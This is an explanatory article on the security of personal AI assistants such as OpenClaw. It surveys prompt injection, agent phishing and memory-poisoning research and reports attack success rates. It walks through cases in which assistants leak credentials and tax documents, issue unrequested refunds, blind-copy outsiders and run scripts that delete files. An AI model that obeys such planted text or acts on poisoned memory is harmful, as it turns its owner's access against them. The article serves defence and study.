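# Security of personal AI assistants with broad access to their owners' computers and accounts

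## What is an OpenClaw-style assistant, and what can it reach?

A personal AI assistant is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that lets it act on a person's accounts and devices. Besides answering in text as a chatbot does, it reads email, opens web pages, runs commands and sends replies, often on a timer with nobody at the keyboard. OpenClaw, a free and open-source program that first appeared in November 2025, is the most visible example. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) likens it to a digital secretary that many people use to organize their inbox, manage their calendar or write code.

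An assistant needs access to its owner's mailbox to answer mail, and this kind of access creates the security problem. The assistant can use any of its access against its owner (the "operator" in OpenClaw's documents) if a stranger tricks it, its software has a flaw, or the model makes a mistake.

### History and adoption

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. The project became CLAWDIS, then Clawdbot, and then Moltbot after Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raised a trademark complaint. It has been called OpenClaw since 30 January 2026. Early security reports use the older names.

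By February the project had caught the attention of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to Fortune's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). Steinberger joined OpenAI that month. He wrote on his blog, steipete, that he next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". He also promised to hand OpenClaw to a foundation, which is now an American non-profit with full-time staff. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the new structure, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is both his employer and one of the foundation's major donors.

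Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes by 933 developers to installation, memory, skills, automations, security and other parts. The release contained roughly half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted. Much of the work went into easier setup. On a first installation, the program now uses what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and API keys (strings of characters that serve as passwords between programs). Newcomers therefore have less to configure and can start their first conversation sooner.

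Nobody has published a good count of users. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars in May 2026 on GitHub, which hosts the code. That was the sixth-highest total on the site, but people use stars to bookmark projects, so they measure interest more than use. The foundation reports 4.5 million new "claws" every week, but it did not define a claw or say how many stay active, and one person can create several. Steinberger's count of contributors is firmer. The AI Corner quoted him as saying that in eight months more than 18,000 people reported a problem or proposed a change, and that almost 3,000 have code in the project.

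Other assistants share much of the design. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which wall programs off from the rest of the machine. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* says its assistant, Hermes, can repeat an instruction at a set interval, such as every ten minutes, whenever the conversation is idle. The large companies have their own versions, which they run themselves. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026) puts its first-week users above 500,000 and its daily users above 250,000, reportedly a stronger start than ChatGPT's mobile app had. ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026) reports that Meta's Nat Friedman acknowledged OpenClaw "heavily inspired" Muse, including the name of the file that defines the assistant's personality. OpenAI's version is Dots.

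### One request from start to finish

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Pirch and colleagues adopt his definition. A tool is an action the model can call, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email.

OpenClaw's account of version 2.0 gives roughly this example. A man's brother sends him an iMessage asking which iPad he bought for their father. Instead of searching his email for the receipt himself, the man tells his assistant that his brother has just written and asks it to find the answer and send it.

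If he types this in Telegram, the message goes to the gateway, the process that connects the chat apps, the credentials, the tools and the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out that installing OpenClaw sets up this gateway on the user's own machine, though most people expect a smarter chatbot. The gateway first checks who sent the message, for instance against a list of permitted accounts or a record of earlier pairing. This check should stop a stranger who finds the assistant's Telegram address.

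The software then assembles the text that the model will read. The model has no built-in information about the owner, so this text has to include any facts about him that a request requires. Pirch and colleagues write the assembly as a function, *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*), where *I* is the assistant's identity, *M* the relevant memories, *T* the available tools, *S* the descriptions of installed skills and *C* the context of the current conversation. The identity comes from a few plain text files, which the assistant fills in after installation by asking its owner some questions, a step called "hatching". The software usually adds warnings against obeying suspicious instructions. These warnings are only text, and no other part of the program enforces them, so later text can override them.

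The loop begins when the model receives a list with two entries, the assembled background and the owner's request. It responds with a tool call, a structured line that names an action and its details, in this case a mailbox search for "iPad". The model cannot run the search itself, so the software reads the call, runs the search, adds the result to the end of the list and sends the whole list back to the model. The list now includes the receipt, and the model produces another tool call to send the brother a message. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a fixed number of steps.

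The gateway delivers a closing message to Telegram, perhaps only "Sent". That may be all the owner sees, but the list still contains the receipt with its address and order number. How much of the list appears in the chat depends on the channel and the settings. In a group chat, a setting that shows the intermediate steps could show the receipt to everyone in the group.

Finally, the assistant has memory. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes working memory for the steps in progress, short-term memory for recent conversations, and long-term memory for lasting knowledge such as the owner's preferences. In this case the assistant might record which iPad the father has, so that it can answer a later question about a charger without searching. An assistant's persistent state consists of the memory, identity and skill files that it reloads in later sessions.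 These files make the assistant more useful over the months, but a bad entry can also remain in them after the conversation that produced it ends.

### Skills, timers and paired devices

The iPad request needed only a mailbox search and a message. For a less familiar job, such as filing expenses in a particular accounting program, the owner can install a skill, which is a folder containing a file of written instructions called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. Skills come from public catalogues called skill marketplaces, including OpenClaw's own, ClawHub. Pirch and colleagues found marketplaces offering more than a million skills.

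A skill is usually closer to a page of advice than to a small program that does the same thing each time. The model reads the page and chooses its tool calls when the skill is used, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model, task or surrounding text. This makes skills flexible and hard to check in advance. A skill can also include its own tools, which puts a stranger's code on the machine too.

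An assistant can also act without waiting for a message. OpenClaw suggests having it watch an inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when homework is due or an activity is coming up. OpenClaw has long had a scheduled wake-up for this kind of work, called the "heartbeat". It is now an ordinary automation job that the owner can edit or delete. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates one such job, a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. The check waits until the assistant is idle, works within the main conversation and reports to the owner in a private message. If nothing needs attention, the model returns the fixed code NO_REPLY and the owner sees no message.

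Timers add a security risk because they let the assistant act while its owner is away. An owner who asks for an inbox summary is at least present when the assistant reads the messages, but a scheduled check can read a stranger's email at three in the morning and act on it before anyone looks at a screen.

The assistant can also reach beyond the machine that runs the gateway to a phone or second computer that the owner has paired with OpenClaw, which calls such a device a "node". According to OpenClaw's *Nodes*, as it stood in May 2026, an Android phone could share its notifications, latest photos, contacts, calendar, call log and text messages, and could send texts if the owner granted permission. A paired computer could run commands, which is useful for someone who keeps the gateway on a home server and files on a laptop.

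On paired Windows and Mac computers, OpenClaw's gateway allowed screenshots by default but required the owner to opt in to taking photos, filming with the camera or recording the screen. Location sharing was off until the owner enabled it. Pairing a device required approval, and approving one that could run commands required administrator rights. Allowing screenshots but not screen recordings by default is debatable, since a single screenshot can show a bank balance or an open password manager.

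### What a typical installation can reach

Access varies between installations because most of it comes from what the owner connects. Pirch and colleagues write that, to work on someone's behalf, these assistants need keys for the language model, credentials for the owner's accounts, local files and plugins for outside services. People already use them to control smart home devices, configure servers and trade shares. The table lists the usual kinds of access, the reason to grant each, and what someone else could do with it.

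| Access | Why the owner wants it | What a hostile user could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Find a document, fill in a spreadsheet, sort receipts | Copy, alter or delete private papers |
| Shell (typed commands to the operating system) | Install software, convert files, do jobs that have no ready-made tool | Run any program that the owner could run |
| Browser with signed-in sessions | Book, order and fill in forms on ordinary websites | Act as the owner on every site where the login is still valid |
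| Email, calendar and chat | Find information, draft replies, arrange meetings | Read years of correspondence, write in the owner's name, reset passwords |
| Payment and trading services | Pay a bill, reorder supplies, place a trade | Spend or transfer money |
| API keys and passwords | Use the model and other services without asking each time | Use those services from another machine and run up charges |
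| Paired phones and computers | Use photos, location and texts; run commands elsewhere | Watch the owner, read login codes sent by text |

The rows of the table overlap. An assistant can often spend money without a separate payment connection, by using a browser that is signed in to a shop with a saved card. Access to email can give it access to other accounts, because many services send password resets there. Shell access can give it much of what the other rows list, because files, browser data and keys are often on the same disk.

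An early episode from Steinberger's own use shows that an assistant can find and use credentials on its owner's computer. He sent his assistant a voice message, although he had never built support for audio. The assistant worked out the file's format from its first few bytes and looked for a way to turn the speech into text. It found an OpenAI key among the settings that the computer makes available to running programs and used a standard command-line tool to send the recording to OpenAI. It then replied to what he had said, which delighted Steinberger and scared him a little.

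He had not given the assistant that key for transcribing audio, but the shell could read it. So an owner who wants to know what an assistant can reach has to check for old keys in forgotten folders and programs already on the machine, as well as the list of connected services.

### Acting with the owner's rights

An assistant normally has no identity separate from its owner's. It sends emails from the owner's address, runs commands under a login on the owner's computer, and places orders with online shops through the owner's browser. As Steinberger put it, these systems "can basically do anything you can do".

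A user's or program's privileges are what an operating system or online service lets it do. An assistant running under the owner's login has the owner's privileges, so if the owner can delete the family photos, the assistant can too, without breaking into anything. The owner can limit this by giving the assistant a separate account with fewer privileges. Microsoft gives the agents in Scout, its product built on OpenClaw, their own identity. Without a separate account or identity, the mail provider and the bank have little way to tell the assistant's requests from the owner's.

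A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests need checking because the two sides do not trust each other. OpenClaw checks senders at one such boundary, the gateway, and has few others behind it. The project assumes "one trust boundary per gateway", with a single owner, or a team whose members trust each other, inside. Two flatmates who share a gateway are therefore inside the same boundary, and neither should rely on the software to keep the other out of their email. For people who do not trust each other, the project recommends separate gateways with separate credentials, and ideally separate machines. It also advises treating anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator, because they can change what the assistant does.

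The gateway can reject a message from a stranger on Telegram, but an email from that stranger reaches the model as soon as the assistant searches the inbox. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant asked to summarize a web page that contains a hidden instruction to disclose what else is in the model's context. If the model complies, it is acting on that instruction rather than on the request for a summary. In the iPad case, an attacker could put such an instruction in a fake receipt. The owner's request and the shop's email end up in the same list, and Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four assistants they tested.

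A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. OpenClaw supports several kinds, but the owner has to switch them on. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the standard container version, in which commands run without a network connection or administrator rights and cannot change the core system files. A command in this container that tried to upload the owner's tax return would fail because it has no network connection. The model is still as easy to fool, but the sandbox limits what it can do through those commands if it is fooled.

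The assistant's blast radius is everything that somebody could read, change, spend or destroy through its remaining access if it acted against its owner. For the school-email assistant, this could be very small. If it can only read one inbox that receives nothing but school mail and send messages to one Telegram chat, the worst case is a leak of school notices and some false alarms. An attacker who controlled the iPad assistant could do far more, because it can search all of the owner's mail and write to his relatives in his name. A modest task doesn't guarantee a small blast radius, which depends on the assistant's access. If the school-email assistant ran under the owner's normal login with the shell enabled, a malicious notice in that inbox could put every file on the computer at risk.

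## How does a stranger's text become a harmful action, and why can the effect last?

Once a stranger's email is in the model's input, the model itself has to treat it as information, not as an order. Language models do this unreliably because of how they work.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model predicts the next token in a sequence, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It writes its tool calls the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with an older weakness in websites. Websites use a language called SQL to send commands to their databases. On a carelessly built site, a visitor could type SQL into a name field and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate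 from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text.

A language model receives the owner's request, the software's warnings and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. It has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands in SQL. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never eliminate this weakness the way they eliminated SQL injection.

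Developers put tags around each part of the text a model reads to label its source, such as the user or a tool, and they train models to obey the user and to use tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags have the intended effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag was around the passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the tags had determined how the models represented the text, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave the user's role an average probability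 of 76 to 88%, and tool output never more than 20%. The messages still sounded like a user's, and this affected how the models represented them more than the tags did.

This confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to upload a secret file while it was summarizing a web page, keeping the command the same but varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the command least strongly as the user's words, and 70% when it did so most strongly. They ran the classifier only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the largest models may be better at telling the roles apart. The result helps explain why models with nearly perfect scores on standard injection tests keep failing against people who reword their attacks, since a model can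 learn to refuse familiar attacks without learning to identify where a command came from.

### The confused deputy

When an assistant obeys a sentence hidden in a stranger's text, it acts with its owner's rights, so the result can be worse than the silly or false text a chatbot might print. Security engineers were calling this the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept its usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for his debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler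 had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The compiler had permission to write to the billing file and used it on behalf of a user who did not. According to Hardy, this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy wanted users to give the compiler a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give.

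An assistant that reads email is in a similar position, because it can open the owner's files and the stranger who wrote the email cannot. The problem is also harder to fix than it was for the compiler, which received the file name separately from its own instructions, whereas the assistant receives the email and its instructions together. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and he advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

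He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A random correspondent cannot read the owner's tax return, so an assistant reading that correspondent's email shouldn't be able to either. This strict rule would have stopped the assistant in the iPad request from writing to the brother once it had read the shop's receipt, unless the software had split the job into separate parts.

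### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an assistant is open to data theft when it combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. These are simpler for owners to check than privileges, which few of them think about.

The route by which data leaves is the easiest of these to overlook. An assistant can leak stolen text by sending an email, but also by loading an image from the web or showing the owner a link to click, because the web address can contain the text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route out. When an owner connects tools from several makers, no vendor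 does this for the combination.

Suppose an owner has connected her mailbox and documents folder to an assistant, and asks it over Telegram to summarize the morning's email.

1. The gateway recognizes her account and lets the request through.
2. The model responds with a tool call that fetches the new messages, and the software adds their text to the list. One comes from a stranger. It looks like a delivery notice, but one paragraph, worded as though the owner had written it, asks for last year's tax return to go to an accountant at an unfamiliar address.
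3. The software sends the whole list back to the model, which takes the paragraph for part of the job and produces a call to find the tax return.
4. The file tool runs with the owner's rights, so the computer opens the document.
5. The model produces a call to email the document to the address in the paragraph. The mail provider sees an ordinary message from the owner's account and delivers it.
6. The model writes the summary, which may list the delivery notice and leave out everything else.

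Removing any of the three conditions would have changed the outcome. Without access to the documents folder, the assistant could not have found the tax return, though the stranger could have asked for something private from the mailbox instead. If the assistant had read mail only from senders the owner had approved, the paragraph would not have entered the list unless someone had taken over an approved sender's account. If the assistant could have sent nothing except its reply to the owner, it could have fetched the tax return but only shown it to her. This last restriction interferes least with the job, because summarizing email doesn't require sending any. However, it has to cover every way the assistant can send data. A sandbox that cuts off the network for shell commands doesn't restrict an email tool that runs outside it.

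The trifecta covers only data theft, so an assistant that lacks one of its three elements can still do damage. A stranger can destroy the owner's files or cancel her subscriptions without getting any data out, as long as the assistant reads untrusted content and has one tool that can do the harm.

Willison is also suspicious of products that promise to filter out "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep sending emails until one gets through. He distinguishes prompt injection, a term he coined, from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the danger that prompt injection poses to users, because a jailbroken chatbot that gives a rude answer mostly embarrasses its maker.

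### When the email is merely plausible

An attacker may not need a hidden instruction. *Phishing for Lobsters*, published by the data-security company Varonis on 9 June 2026, describes four phishing tests on an OpenClaw assistant named Pinchy. The researchers gave Pinchy a Gmail inbox full of realistic but invented business mail, including cloud credentials and a customer list. One agent read each incoming message and planned a response, and a second carried out the plan with a browser, a shell and Google's office tools. The researchers tried a generic set of instructions, which covered only productivity, and a strict set, which also told the assistant to beware of phishing and to verify senders before acting. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

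In the first test, someone using the team lead's name, Dan, wrote from an outside Gmail address, claimed there was an emergency and asked for access to a test system. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent him cloud access keys, database passwords and login details for a server. In the second, a casual message asked for the week's customer export for a presentation, and Pinchy sent it, with contact and contract details for 247 business customers. Pinchy failed both tests under both the generic and the strict instructions. After the first failure, it wrote in its reasoning that it should have verified the sender.

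Pinchy did better against technical tricks. In one test, a fake gift-card offer led to a phishing page. Under the generic instructions, Pinchy opened the page and entered made-up credentials, then stopped when the page rejected them. Under the strict instructions, it refused at once. The last test used OAuth, the standard way to give an app access to an account without sharing the password. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy looked up which site would receive access, judged it suspicious and stopped.

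Varonis calls the first two cases "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from prompt injection, because the attacker openly makes a believable request instead of hiding commands in data. The company concedes that the line is blurred, and the distinction hardly matters to the owner, since the same three conditions made both leaks possible. The assistant could investigate an OAuth request but did not act on a sender's address that was visibly wrong. An ordinary program can compare an address with a staff directory without a language model. Varonis similarly recommends that software block email to addresses the assistant has never written to, or hold it until a person approves. This would have stopped both leaks even though the model was fooled.

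The tests show that such leaks can happen, but not how often. Varonis, which sells data-security products, did not report how many times it ran each scenario. It says the extra safety instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates" but doesn't give the rates.

### How one email becomes a standing rule

The assistant leaks the tax return only once, but an attacker can gain more by planting something in its memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the owner likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might record the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, even after the email has left its context or the owner has deleted it.

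Memory poisoning occurs when hostile text is saved in an assistant's memory and affects its later behavior. The identity files and skills that an assistant loads in later sessions can be poisoned in the same way. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes the usual progression, in which hostile text enters the context, leads to an action, changes stored state, and may then spread to other systems.

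Storing the text makes it more dangerous because it removes the evidence of where the text came from. While the claim about invoices is still in an email, the software can label it as outside content. In OpenClaw's memory file, it sits beside things the owner really said. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, point out that OpenClaw loads these files with no indication of how much authority each line should have. They planted a harmless habit in an assistant's memory, adding a short "Risk and Assumption Review" to documents, and then gave the assistant 30 office tasks. It added the review in 14 of them, although none of the tasks required one. When the user's instruction ruled out the review, the assistant never added it. When the memory also contained a general policy against unrequested additions, the assistant still added the review in 4 tasks. Owners can therefore overrule a false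 memory, but they have to guess beforehand what it might contain.

A poisoned rule can also take effect without changing the results the owner sees. In another test by Ma and colleagues, incoming messages told the assistant to blind-copy an outside address on future emails. In all three runs, it began doing so after a single exposure. The researchers sent a reworded version of the rule every day, and the assistant was still adding the address after the tenth. The emails were otherwise correct, so an owner reading them would have had little reason to look for a problem.

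### A test on a live installation

The best-known measurements come from *Your Agent, Their Asset*, which Wang, Tu and colleagues published in April 2026. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to local files and two real services, Gmail and the payment service Stripe. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved. The study divides persistent state into knowledge (the memory file), identity (the files that describe the assistant's character, its owner and its rules) and capability (the skills).

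The researchers wrote 12 scenarios. Half involved leaking private information, such as API keys, customer records, a passport scan or psychiatric notes. The other half involved actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as issuing refunds, cancelling subscriptions, ending a contract by email or deleting the assistant's own workspace. They ran 88 cases for each model: 12 without poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity files and 26 with poisoned skills. They averaged the results over five runs.

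The attacks had two phases. In the refund scenario, the first message got the assistant to record that its owner regularly issued refunds. In a later session, a second message asked for "the usual refund pass", and the assistant refunded a batch of charges without asking for confirmation, which it had done when the false memory was absent. An identity attack recorded an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and a later request to back up some settings sent the API keys to that address. One of the skill attacks used a tool for looking up internet addresses, which gave correct answers while a hidden script deleted the workspace.

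Wang, Tu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action without checking first. They counted refusals, requests for confirmation and clarifying questions as defences. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
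| Knowledge | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 64.3 |
| Skills | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 68.3 |

The assistants usually saved false memories. Opus 4.6 accepted 75% of the false entries meant for its long-term memory file, and the other three models each accepted at least 98%. Acceptance was somewhat lower for identity files, ranging from 65.4% for Opus to 96.2% for GPT-5.4. The models also tended to act on false memories more often when they came from the long-term memory file. Opus acted on 80% of those it loaded from the file, but only 40% of those planted earlier in the same conversation. The gap was smaller for Sonnet and Gemini, and GPT-5.4 showed almost none.

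The last row of the table combines two different attacks. Some skills put the harmful instruction in their written directions, which the model reads, and these attacks worked 75% of the time on Sonnet and 3.3% of the time on Opus. Other skills hid it in a script. A better model helps much less against these attacks because the assistant usually ran the script without reading it. They worked every time on both Sonnet and Opus, and 77.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, which sometimes inspected a script and refused to run it.

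The experiment's figures are limited as evidence about strangers because the test program sent its messages over Telegram, the owner's own channel. The first phase therefore largely measured whether an assistant writes down what its apparent owner tells it, which it usually should. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier work on memory poisoning on similar grounds, because the attacks required direct access to the agent or its memory, and hence the user's credentials. The skill attacks likewise began with the bad skill already installed. In 12 of the 76 poisoned cases, both phases took place in one conversation, so those cases do not test persistence. The second phase is more informative than the first because it shows what an assistant does once a false entry is in place, however it got there.

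### Warnings, checklists and locked files

Wang, Tu and colleagues also tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates under poisoning. The first added safety facts to its memory, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules of conduct to its identity files, such as confirming before acting on outside services. The third was a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the assistant to go through before any consequential action, including whether the owner clearly requested the action and whether it can be undone. The figures are again attack success rates in per cent.

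| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules in identity files | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| GuardianClaw checklist | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist did best, probably because it makes the assistant examine the action, while the other two only add text for the assistant to weigh against a false memory. But it did little against hidden scripts, and it worked only when the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When GuardianClaw was installed but not loaded this way, attacks using poisoned knowledge still succeeded 71.7% of the time and those using poisoned identity files 76.2%, because the assistant did not open the checklist on its own. An owner who installs a security skill and assumes it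 is running may have very little protection.

The fourth defence, file protection, dealt with the writing of entries rather than their later use. It added an instruction to show the user any change to the memory or identity files that could affect future behaviour, and to wait for approval. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. Harmless updates of the same form, such as a note of the owner's refund policy, all went through without protection. With it, only 13.2% went through on Sonnet, 10.0% on Opus, 0.9% on GPT-5.4 and 0.5% on Gemini. Sonnet let through a slightly larger share of the attacks (16.8%) than of the legitimate updates.

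The study concludes from this that there is a basic conflict between an assistant's ability to learn and its safety, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The assistant had been told to propose a change and wait, so an update counted as blocked may only have been waiting for approval. If the owner answers, the assistant can still learn, with one extra message each time. However, the models failed to tell good updates from bad ones, so the owner would have to do it, and an entry like the false backup address looks ordinary.

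### Is the weakness structural?

Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is "structural rather than model-specific", because poisoning raised the success rate on every model they tried and at least tripled it on the most resistant one. But their results also show that the model matters. Poisoned knowledge worked twice as often on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.6, although both ran in the same OpenClaw software. Newer models have since replaced all four that they tested, so the percentages describe particular models in the spring of 2026 and don't measure the risk of an installation running today.

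A better test of the claim is to keep the model and change the software, as Ma and colleagues did in October 2026. Their attackers controlled only emails, chat posts, forum posts and marketplace listings, so the objection about Telegram doesn't apply. Some attacks made the assistant copy messages to an outsider, and others made it rely on the attacker's source of information. On ordinary OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in a later session in 372 of 480 trials. Each model had 120 trials, and the attack succeeded in 105 with GLM-5.2, 97 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 86 with Qwen3.7-Plus and 84 with GPT-5.5.

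They then reorganized the assistant's memory without changing the models. Claims from outside went into a low-trust area that the assistant's planning and acting components could not read. A separate component moved a claim into trusted memory only if the claim agreed with what was already there. Successful attacks fell to 6 out of 480, and the assistant still completed its task in 458 trials. With Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claim was still in the low-trust area, where the assistant could not act on it, in 119 of 120 trials.

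This is strong evidence that the way memory is arranged causes much of the problem, and suggests that assistants can keep learning while being harder to poison. But the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, and they ran only 30 trials in which the attacker knew how the defence worked. Their prototype's barriers were also separate instructions and tool lists, which are weaker than barriers enforced by an operating system.

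The surrounding software also mattered in other experiments. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid rules in documents and ran the same three models in OpenClaw and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On average, the rule entered memory in 73.7% of trials on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. It caused a leak in 55.5% of later-session trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. With one model, Qwen3-Max, the leak rate was 30.8% on OpenClaw and 70.0% on Claude Code. In many settings, a written warning reduced the number of rules that entered memory, but it gave little protection against those already there.

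Yang and colleagues poisoned all five of the memory systems they compared, which store information in forms ranging from extracted facts to linked notes, though the later effects differed greatly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, so behavior that owners value also adds to the risk.

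The choice of model still matters, but which model is safer depends on the attack. In the undefended trials by Ma and colleagues, the rule for copying chat messages to an outsider worked on GPT-5.5 in 29 of 30 trials and on Qwen3.7-Plus in only 10. A misleading marketplace listing planted by the attacker worked on GPT-5.5 in 4 of 30 trials and on Qwen in 18. An owner who chose either model for its resistance to one of these attacks would have been badly exposed to the other.

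## Who may give the assistant orders, and where has that check failed?

Since a model cannot reliably tell its owner's words from a stranger's, other software has to decide whose messages reach it. In OpenClaw, that software is mainly the gateway. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes how the developers intend this to work and lists the kinds of bug report they will reject.

### The trust model

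OpenClaw assumes one trust boundary per gateway, so everyone who can message an assistant can tell it to use its tools. Suppose a woman adds her assistant to a family group chat so that her brother can ask it about holiday dates. If the assistant can also read her email and run commands, he can ask it to do that too, unless she has restricted the tools available in that chat.

The developers write that most failures are simple ones in which somebody messaged the assistant and it did what they asked. They advise the owner to decide first who can talk to the assistant, either by pairing individual accounts or by listing the permitted ones. Next, the owner should settle where it may act, including which group chats it joins, which tools it has and which devices it can use. The model comes last because the developers assume that someone will manage to manipulate it, and they want the damage to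 be small when that happens.

This order fits the experiments on poisoned memory, in which written warnings to the model often failed. But the identity check does not cover emails that the assistant fetches from the owner's inbox, so protection against malicious emails has to come mainly from limiting the assistant's scope.

The project closes some kinds of report without action, including complaints that people who distrust each other can read each other's conversations on a shared gateway, and attacks that consist of prompt injection alone. An attack that begins with prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. Under this rule, the phishing emails that got Varonis's test assistant to send out database passwords did not reveal a flaw in OpenClaw, because the assistant had permission to use the mailbox. Snyk, which catalogs software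 flaws, lists a case that does count, in which prompt injection could lead a model to change the operator's protected settings. The gateway should have prevented that change.

The distinction is reasonable for maintainers, who can add a missing permission check but cannot patch a model's tendency to be fooled by malicious instructions. It also means that the list of published flaws leaves out much of the risk to an owner. For example, a version of OpenClaw with no known vulnerabilities could still be tricked into emailing its owner's tax return to a stranger.

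### Gateways open to the internet

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that the project recommends connecting from other devices through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login. Many owners put the gateway directly on the public internet instead.

Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, found 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026. It searched for control pages with either of two earlier project names in the title, so it would have missed any that already showed the new name. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 in February, but at only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.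 CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, which covers the period up to 18 March, reports more than 135,000 in 82 countries.

*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports the latest of these counts, 63,070 live installations on 31 March, and describes a sharp fall since February. That is still almost three times what Censys found in January, though the two scans used different methods and the number of users had grown in between. The counts are too inconsistent to show a trend, but they all show that tens of thousands of owners had ignored the advice.

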